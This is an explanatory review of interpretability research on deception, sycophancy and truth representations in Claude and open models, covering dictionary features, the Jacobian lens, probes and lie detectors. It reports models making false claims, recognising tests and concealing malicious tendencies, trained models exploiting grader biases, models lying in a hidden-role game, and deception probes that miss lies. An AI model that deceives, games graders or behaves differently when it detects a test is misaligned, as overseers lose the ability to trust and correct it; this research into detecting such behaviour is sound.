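A separate feature fires on sarcastic praise, including "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!" Such insults use much the same words as sincere compliments, so a feature that picks them out must respond to more than vocabulary. The sarcasm feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries and the sycophantic-praise feature from the smallest, so the two may still overlap.

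### Secrecy, betrayal and a word that Sonnet claimed to forget

Most of the features for deception and power-seeking respond to stories about people. The secrecy feature fires on black operations, donations under a pseudonym and secret court orders. A feature for biding one's time fires on characters who wait years for revenge. Other features respond to people saying they want to seize power and to villains' plots to take over the world.

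Templeton and colleagues call another feature "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The texts that activate it most include ones about a company that changes the terms after buying another, platforms that introduce advertising once they are dominant, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. In an appendix, they describe the same feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the examples better and is much less alarming. The range of examples is some evidence that the feature is abstract, but nothing about it is specific to AI.

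Clamping the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum activation made Sonnet plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad, where the prompt let it think aloud before answering. Templeton and colleagues say that features in this group generally cause the matching behaviour, but their worked example is secrecy, and they give no example for seizing power.

In one case, Sonnet made a false claim without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer can't do that. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active, which otherwise fires on dilemmas. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. It also answered truthfully when they clamped a feature for openness and honesty.

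The researchers found the conflict feature by looking at which features were active at that moment, and they say they might not have predicted it. A monitor limited to features labelled as deception could easily have missed it. A probe has the same weakness, because someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

### How well the labels fit

Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four features, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. The features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each one, they took about 1,000 tokens on which the feature was active and asked Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, to score how well the text matched the label. A score of 0 meant the feature was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 that it was only vaguely related, 2 that it was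 loosely related to the marked text, and 3 that it cleanly identified the marked text.

Strong activations scored well for all four features, and weak ones scored worse. The weak activations were still related to the features' concepts. For example, the bridge feature fires faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen features were more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the previous layer.

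*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the bridge feature mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. A label can fit a feature's strongest activations without fitting most of its activations. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, and all 50 strong activations but only 200 of the 950 weak ones are on topic. The label then fits only a quarter of the total. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strongest activations affect the model most. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to explain what the model does, but less so if the feature is used as an alarm set to go off at low activity.

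The researchers chose the four features because their meanings were simple enough to score, and they give no such ratings for deception, sycophancy or insecure code. Those labels rest on interpreting the strongest examples and on steering. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present and matters more for catching a model lying. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring it. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and the bridge feature had the highest average activity of all features in each language. They show no equivalent test for the safety features, so the evidence that those features are abstract comes from images and from the mix of code and prose.

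### Knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying

Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Their evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others. A feature that fires on stories of betrayal shows that the model represents betrayal, as any model trained on novels and news should.

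Steering is evidence of what a model can do, but that evidence is qualified because the researchers had to raise features far above their maximum. Sonnet normally refuses to write an email asking someone to send money, but with a scam-email feature at 10 times its maximum, it wrote one asking for a million dollars. The model could already write such an email, and later training had taught it to refuse. When the researchers turned a hatred feature up to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for writing it. They describe this as forcing the model to do something its training had taught it to resist. Anthropic's summary similarly says that the sycophancy feature means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

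To show that a model lies, researchers have to observe it without steering. The only such case among the deception experiments is Sonnet's answer to a request to forget a word, and it isn't clear that Sonnet represented that answer as false. A model can give a false answer without being in a deceptive state. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for assistants in dialogue to −2 times its maximum and asked Sonnet who it was, it answered that it was a person there to help. The clamping had apparently removed the part of the model's persona that identifies it as an AI.

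Active features are equally hard to interpret. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet how it felt, or what it was like to be Sonnet, the active features included one for people who insincerely reply "I'm fine" and one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They note that a model might use the second feature while explaining that its training aims to make it harmless. They also say they have not shown that any of the features are useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

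### No smaller model to compare with

The 2024 work doesn't measure how these features change with model size. Templeton and colleagues only briefly contrast Sonnet with the one-layer model they had studied before, whose features Anthropic calls "rather superficial". The contrast is real, but it is little evidence of how features change as models grow, because a one-layer model has no middle layers and can't form concepts that take several layers to compute. Studying it can't show whether a model with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters has a feature for insecure code.

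The features for bugs, insecure code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, inner conflict and honesty all come from the smallest of Sonnet's dictionaries, which has about 1 million features. Those for backdoors, treacherous turns and scam emails come from the largest. If a Gemma dictionary of the same size as Sonnet's smallest has no feature for flattery, its size alone is probably not the reason, unless flattery is much rarer in its training text.

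In seven cases, Templeton and colleagues compared steering with a feature to steering with an average-difference direction, a simpler method, built from only one or two examples of a concept and their contrasts. The direction worked as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement. It failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and the production of methamphetamine, where the feature succeeded. They add that such directions might do as well or better with more examples, so the failures are stronger evidence about very small samples than about the method.

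### Reading what a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses one tool on several Claude models of different sizes. The tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, needs no dictionary. For each layer $\ell$ it measures how a small change in the residual stream at one token position, $t$, affects the stream after the last layer, at that position and at every later position $t'$:

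$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix of the model's vocabulary vectors gives a direction in layer $\ell$ for each token. If the stream points strongly along the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to write "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next. Averaging separates this general disposition from what the model is about to write in one particular text.

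The researchers can also swap two concepts by measuring how far the stream extends along each concept's direction and exchanging the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swap "spider" for "ant", the model answers 6.

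The name "global workspace" comes from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a limited set of these word directions plays a similar role in Claude. About 25 are typically active at once, in layers from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity. The researchers take no position on whether this has anything to do with subjective experience.

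That small share has a surprisingly large effect on the model's answers. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, the researchers averaged the model's activity to find a direction for that step, much as one would build a simple probe, and split the direction into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent. When they held the workspace fixed while swapping the outside part, the rate fell to 6 per cent. This should worry anyone who uses a probe to look for deception, since most of the direction it finds may have little to do with what the model goes on to say.

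While Sonnet 4.5 read search results that contained a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model), the lens showed words that marked the results as suspicious. In alignment tests, it showed words for leverage, manipulation and panic, as well as "fake" and "fictional", even when the model's written answer left them out. "Fake" and "fictional" suggest that the model had recognised a test, and when the researchers removed their representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. The researchers also examined two models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited the biases of the system that graded it.

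The removal experiment comes closer to showing what a model actually does than anything in the 2024 study, because it removes something from the model's own state instead of adding an unusually strong signal. The word lists alone need more careful interpretation. In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens both when the model had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about the language, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. Similarly, "manipulation" in a readout could be a concept the model has registered but isn't acting on.

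The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could detect "biding one's time" only through some related word. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise.

Gurnee and colleagues make a limited comparison of models by size. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step redirected the answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each question counted once, that would be 27 questions for Haiku and 35 for each of the others. The gap of eight questions is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, and the rate did not rise from Sonnet to Opus.

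A second measurement gave a similar result. The researchers told each model to think about something, such as citrus fruit, while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept appeared in the lens more often in the larger models. Both comparisons use the same tool on models from the same company, which removes two of the usual confounds. But Anthropic has not published the sizes of the three models, and neither comparison measures deception.

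Outsiders can repeat this kind of test on models whose sizes are public. Neuronpedia hosts lens readouts for open models, and *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one of them.

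## The same concepts in open models up to 70 billion parameters

Researchers have looked for sycophancy, deception and truthfulness in open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They have mostly used probes and steering directions, so their results don't correspond one to one with Claude's features.

Detecting lies is harder than probing a model to see what it represents or steering it to see what affects its behaviour, because a lie detector must recognise kinds of lie that were not in its training data.

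Most of these studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie, for example, a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector with a lower AUROC tends to rank lies below honest answers.

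### Giving in to pushback, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen compared planning across sizes of a single model family, and in 2026 researchers made similar comparisons for abstract concepts. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied one form of sycophancy in five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models. They asked each model trivia questions and then had the user object, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A model "flips" if it gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.

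They looked for questions on which a model flipped under one kind of objection and held firm under another. For each such question $q$ in the set $Q$, they subtracted the average activity before a firm reply from the average activity before a flip, and then averaged over questions:

$$d = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{h}_q^{\,\text{flip}} - \bar{h}_q^{\,\text{hold}}\right).$$

Comparing within a question keeps the direction from just separating hard questions from easy ones. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions and decided in advance that an AUROC of 0.70 would count as usable. The table gives the result at each model's best layer, with the rates at which pushback turned right answers wrong (flips) and wrong answers right (recoveries).

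| Model | AUROC of the direction | Flip rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

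No model below 7B passes, and all three larger ones do. An earlier study by the same pair, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), also found no usable direction at 1B and 1.5B. The small models still seem to hold a weak version of the signal, because each direction did better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, except at 0.5B, where only 17 questions were usable.

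The evidence for growth with model size is weaker than the pass marks suggest. The Llama values rise gradually past a threshold that the researchers chose, and Qwen's value drops from the 7B model to the 14B model. Each of the other models had only 61 to 84 usable questions, so small differences are hard to interpret.

Aamir and Bin Adil then tested whether the models use the direction. With $\hat{d}$ as the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the activity $h$ at every layer by

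$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d},$$

which erases whatever the activity has along $\hat{d}$. In Qwen2.5 7B the flip rate on new questions fell from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the drop of 1.2 to 8.3 points. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B or, more surprisingly, in Llama 3.1 8B. They postponed the test at 14B for reasons of cost and expect no effect there. So they have shown control in one model out of three tested, and nobody knows whether it grows with size.

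The flip and recovery rates changed more smoothly. At 0.5B the flip rate was five times the recovery rate, and at 7B the two were about equal. The ratio was already improving between 0.5B and 3B, where the direction got no clearer, so a clearer direction can't be the main reason for the improvement.

Such comparisons are sensitive to numerical precision. Running a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed about one in ten of the labels for flips and other outcomes, which could hide or create a five-point effect. The pair therefore ran everything at 32 bits.

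### Sycophancy directions between 4 and 30 billion parameters

A more widely used sycophancy direction comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, which covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activity when it displays a trait and when it doesn't. To build one, researchers compare the model's replies when it is told to show the trait with its replies when it is told to avoid it. They can then use the vector to monitor the trait or change how strongly the model shows it, so sycophancy is both represented and controllable in models of this size.

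*Steering at the Source* (2026), a later study of persona vectors, defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. This broad definition covers both the kind of praise that Claude's sycophantic-praise feature represents and giving in to pushback, so a vector built from it could work because of either one.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) built separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. In Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B, adding one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two mostly unchanged. The separation already exists at 4B, where Aamir and Bin Adil might have expected no usable direction. Their test was harder, though, because they had to predict from one state whether the model would flip, whereas steering only has to push the model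 towards a behaviour it can already produce.

Even sycophantic agreement may not be a single concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built one direction for going along with a user's false facts and another for going along with a user's opinions. In Gemma 3 12B the two directions are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B the similarity is −0.11. Steering Llama with the matching direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 per cent and of opinion sycophancy by 59 per cent, compared with 11 and 19 per cent for the other direction. Gemma's concept of sycophancy looks more general, but the models differ in both family and size, so either could be the reason.

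Successfully steering a model also doesn't show which mechanism it normally uses. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* cites a test in which persona vectors for doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy by 68 to 98 per cent as much as a purpose-built vector did. Those persona vectors were largely independent of the sycophancy direction, so there is evidently more than one way to make a model less sycophantic.

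Models probably don't need to be large to form such directions either. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. It found that persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, appeared early and stayed stable. The same was true of Apertus 8B. A 7B model can therefore form these directions from its general training text, well before developers train it as a chat assistant.

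### Deception probes from 1 to 27 billion parameters

Two studies of deception reached different results for small models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones written by Llama and Qwen models of 1.5B to 14B. At 1.5B the probes did no better than chance. Above 7B they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and more than 90 per cent on versions further trained for reasoning. That extra training added at least ten points without adding parameters, so the effect of training is about as visible here as the effect of size.

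By contrast, Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 for Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. The scores are probably this high because the probes learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie. Kumar's system prompts told the models to answer either honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway, and the probe flagged these as confidently as the successful lies. Even a 1B model can easily register an instruction to lie, whether or not it has any general concept of deception.

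The probes transferred poorly to other kinds of lie. When Kumar tested them on answers that contradicted the model's own separately measured beliefs, the AUROC was 0.217 at 1B, 0.215 at 4B, 0.753 at 12B and 0.147 at 27B, with no steady improvement or decline with size. The probes show that an instruction is represented, but they don't work as detectors on new cases.

Kumar concludes that deception isn't a single direction, partly because the direction along which the activity varies most separates honest from deceptive examples with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That argument is weak, since the full probe is also a single direction and has an AUROC of nearly 1. The failed transfers are better evidence because they suggest that different kinds of lying have different directions. Boxo and colleagues also found many directions that encode deception, from 20 in Qwen 3B to nearly 100 in Qwen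 14B.

A separate experiment seemed to show larger models doing worse. Kumar asked the models to answer in various styles, such as those of a pirate, a child or a robot, and the average AUROC was 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. In a second experiment, training the probe on four of the styles raised the 27B average to 0.983 on the four it had not seen, so Kumar attributes the drop to narrow training data. But the second experiment also probed the 27B model at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and there even a probe trained without the extra styles averaged about 0.92. The choice of layer therefore accounts for most of the apparent drop with size.

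The trend is cleaner for a different abstract concept, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe performance rises with model size in four families (Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS), roughly following a power law. These results concern only what the models represent, and the probes could also be picking up the exam-like wording of test prompts, a worry that applies to Kumar's results too.

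### Truth in Llama, from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied truth directions in Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B by comparing the models' activity on simple true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The 7B model grouped the statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false comparisons, but the direction for "larger than" pointed the opposite way from the direction for "smaller than", as one would expect if the model represented which number is bigger and not whether the sentence is true. In the 70B model, a common direction separated true from false statements of both kinds.

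They then shifted the activity at the end of a statement along a probe's direction to see whether this changed the model's judgment of the statement as true or false. They scored the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated a false statement just like a true one. The test statements were Spanish–English translations. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations worked about equally well at both sizes (0.85 at 13B and 0.81 at 70B). A direction learned from number comparisons scored only 0.26 at 13B but 0.66 at 70B. This is the study's best evidence that the larger model has a more abstract concept of truth, because statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common apart from being true or false.

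In the control experiment, a direction built from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, scored 0.70 at 13B and 0.68 at 70B. Truth and likelihood correlate almost perfectly for Spanish translations, so part of the shift's effect may have been to change how expected the sentence was. But likelihood can't be the full explanation, because probes for likelihood failed on other datasets where true statements are the unlikely ones.

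Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the size comparison with newer models. They trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 2 13B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Llama 3.1 8B is barely larger than Llama 2 7B but matched Llama 2 13B, so training matters as well as size. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise up to 70B. The standard was lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a transfer.

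Another study suggests that the choice of layer may explain some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers it handled them well. At layer 12, a general truth direction and a direction that flips with negation explained about equal shares of the variation. Bao and colleagues read the 8B model at layers 12 and 13, which may have been before the general direction became dominant. The study also found that truth directions were much less reliable when a model had to count or calculate before it could judge a statement.

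Training may also matter more than size in a simpler test. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) uses signals in the feed-forward blocks to choose the true answer to a question. Accuracy rose with size in both families tested, from 65.98 to 70.23 per cent between Llama 2 7B and 13B, and from 70.33 to 78.36 per cent between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. However, the 2B Gemma model was about as accurate as the 13B Llama.

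A truth direction may not help much with sycophancy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical. The probes transferred to most of the other kinds but failed on sycophantic lying, and training a base model to be a chat model moved sycophantic lying further from the rest. Directions specific to one kind of truth also worked better than general ones for controlling the model. A model can therefore have a general truth direction without using it to decide what to tell a user who is wrong.

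### Lie detectors at 70 billion parameters

According to Kumar, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.999. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for the same model on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie, so honest errors are not counted as lies.

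Its hardest dataset consists of answers in which a model denies knowing something hazardous that it has shown it does know. The benchmark's own probe for Llama, which reads layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained in the same way at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936. But when it was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC only measures whether lies rank above honest answers from the same dataset.

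Al Zami and colleagues tried a deception direction that needs no labelled lies. Building on work by Mahadik and Skapars on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, they had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters and averaged its activity for each role. They then subtracted the mean of the honest roles from the mean of the deceptive ones to get the direction.

The published version of the direction did badly on the denials of knowledge, so the researchers added ten roles, including characters who pretend not to know things. The new direction averaged 0.899 over five datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe at the same layer and 0.682 for the benchmark's own probe. That is decent transfer to new kinds of lie, but at a cutoff that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, the direction caught fewer than half of the lies.

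Part of the widened direction's success comes from wording, because it responds to denials and nearly every lie about hazardous knowledge is a denial. To test this, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and the rest honest. The direction's AUROC dropped to 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached up to 0.733. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

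A different direction did slightly better. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, wrote the same denial into its reply each time, and took the difference between the average activity for the two sets. On the identical replies, this knowledge direction scored 0.793, which suggests that the 70B model's activity reflects whether it can answer a question, even when its reply says it can't. The margin over random directions is small. The result held clearly in Mistral Small 24B, only just in Qwen2.5 72B, and not in Gemma 3 27B, where only 34 lies were available.

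Performance showed little sign of depending on size across the same four models. When each model replayed the roles itself, the widened role-play direction averaged 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, 0.899 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.762 on Mistral Small 24B and 0.441, worse than chance, on Qwen2.5 72B, the largest. Qwen stayed in character much less often than the others. The researchers found a prompt that fixed this, but the direction still failed, and they don't know why.

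They also tested, on Llama alone, whether adding the direction to the model's activity makes it conceal more. They gave it 27 scenarios, each with an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the direction lowered the disclosure score (1 for revealing the fact, 0 for hiding it) from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. This suggests that the direction controls concealment in a 70B model, but the evidence is one answer per scenario, scored by one AI reader. The steered answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, which may be how the direction lowers the score.

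### Labelled deception features when a model lies

The studies above use directions that researchers built from examples. A feature with the right label would be closer to what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features respond to real lies, using an adapted party game in which players hide their team. The researchers gave each model a transcript in which it was the secret leader, the other players demanded to know its side, and a lie would help it win. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had only a couple of attempts.

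They then looked at the open dictionaries for Gemma 2. Features that another model had labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. One feature, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably, so the dictionary did capture some part of the situation, under a label that fits a hidden role rather well. The worked example of steering Claude 3 Sonnet towards deceit also used a feature for secrecy.

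DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's interface to turn down more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. The model still lied about its team, even with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its minimum. Turning the features up also made no difference, but this result is uninformative because the model was already lying. To check the method, they suppressed a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

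They describe the results as preliminary, and there are a few possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, as some labels in this dictionary plainly are. The lie may depend on many features at once, or on a layer the dictionary doesn't cover. The model may also represent bluffing in a game as playing a game, so that features for betrayal don't fire. None of these explanations would mean that the 70B model lacks a concept of deception.

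Unlabelled features did separate two kinds of response in a second experiment. The researchers gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama 70B and compared its average features when it made the trade and when it refused. The two groups formed distinct clusters in the 70B model's dictionary and in one for an 8B model. But the most distinctive features in the 8B dictionary concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they distinguish trades from refusals without necessarily detecting deception.

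Other attempts with dictionaries have also found the concept of deception without gaining much from it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers trained on Gemma 2 27B's dictionary features with ones trained on its raw activity, about two-thirds of the way through the model. On most datasets the features did about as well or slightly worse, so the dictionary had kept the information about deception without making it easier to read. Features sometimes helped when the model lied under pressure about harmful topics. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steered features chosen for their connection with deception, and most of the ones it lists have labels about secrets and revealing them.

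*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also picked its sycophancy features by their descriptions, from one layer each of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, and tracked them while the models reasoned towards an answer. The researchers rescaled each feature separately, so the results show when a feature's activation rises but not whether it is stronger in one model than in another. None of these dictionary studies tests a feature for insecure code, the concept with the clearest evidence of abstraction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

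## Language-independent circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Translation is a good test of abstraction because a sentence and its translation mean the same thing but may not share a single word. Templeton and colleagues tried the Golden Gate Bridge feature in six other languages and showed that Claude 3 Sonnet recognises the same topic in each, but not that it uses the same features to work out its answers. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features across languages by tracing how it completes the same sentence in English, French and Chinese.

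The English prompt, `The opposite of "small" is "`, ends just after an opening quotation mark, so the model has to supply the missing word. Haiku answers "big" in English, "grand" in French and "大" in Chinese. For each prompt, the researchers built a feature circuit from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

### How Haiku finds the opposite of "small"

The correct completion depends on the operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a separate group of features for each.

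On the words "small", "petit" and "小", early layers activate features that respond to smallness in many languages. The French word "contraire" is split into several tokens, and early-layer features combine these and activate abstract features that also respond to other languages. At the last position in the prompt, a group of antonym features fires in the middle layers, followed by features that promote words for "large", which are also shared between the languages. Other features represent the language itself. Some fire on an opening quotation mark in French text, and others on the start of a Chinese document. They activate the output features that express the shared concept of largeness in the right language.

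The link between "antonym" and "large" is missing from the circuit. The antonym features seem to work by changing what attention heads attend to, which a feature circuit can't show. Lindsey and colleagues mark the link with a dotted line and call the case a kind of counterexample to their own method. Evidence for the link therefore has to come from changing the features and observing what the model does.

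The amount of sharing depends on how it is counted. The researchers put 27 features into groups they labelled multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three circuits after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer. So a feature can be active in all three languages but matter to the answer in only one or two. The 27 exclude features that track language, so 20 out of 27 is not the share of all active features shared by the three prompts.

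The lower count rules out the simplest version of the claim of shared machinery, in which Haiku uses one fixed set of features in every language, but it doesn't refute the claim itself. The count may also understate the sharing, because dictionaries split concepts and two features with the same role can look like different mechanisms. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, examined twelve English prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Some of the differences between the French and Chinese circuits therefore probably come from the transcoder as well.

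### Changing one part at a time

If the operation, the operand and the language are separate, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the others. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with each.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers ran an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" and found a group of synonym features at about the same depth as the antonym features. On the antonym prompts, they then pushed the antonym features below zero and activated the synonym features. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one, although the synonym features came from an English prompt. The features for "large" also became less active, which supports the connection shown by the dotted line from "antonym" to "large".

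The swap required unnaturally high activity in the synonym features. The researchers set these features to 6 times their activity on the synonym prompt, and the answer started to change at about 4 times that activity. *Circuit Tracing* reports that such overshooting is common in these experiments and suggests that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The transcoder misses some of the model's activity, and the researchers apply a change only up to a chosen layer, so part of a feature's normal effect is lost. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control the operation, but not that they control it alone at their normal strength.

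The threshold of about 4 was similar in all three languages. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its Texas features with features for other places. Replacing them with features for something other than an American state took a stronger intervention, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the new features fitted the circuit less naturally. By the same reasoning, if the synonym features belonged mainly to English, they should have needed a stronger intervention in Chinese than in English, but they didn't.

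To change the operand, the researchers replaced the smallness features on "small", "petit" or "小" with heat features taken from an English prompt about "hot". Haiku then produced the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. Many features activate on "small" and "hot", so the researchers chose those with the most influence on the answer in the feature circuit.

To change the language, they replaced the features that detect it, in the first few layers at the last position, with those for another language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing in Spanish. The two experiments used different tools on different models, but they suggest that a model can represent the name of a language separately from the signal that makes it write in that language.

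Some results of these swaps inside the model were inevitable, so they add little evidence. Features earlier in the circuit than the intervention stayed the same because layers can't influence the layers before them. Direct effects of one feature on the next also match the circuit by construction, up to the layer where the researchers stop intervening. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the change in the model's answer as the most important check. The swaps of the operation, the operand and the language all passed it.

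These results concern one very simple sentence. Lindsey and colleagues say that their circuits gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The antonym circuit is good evidence that Haiku can compute this way, but it provides little evidence of how often it does.

### English as the default

Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. To produce "grand" or "大", the model relies more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

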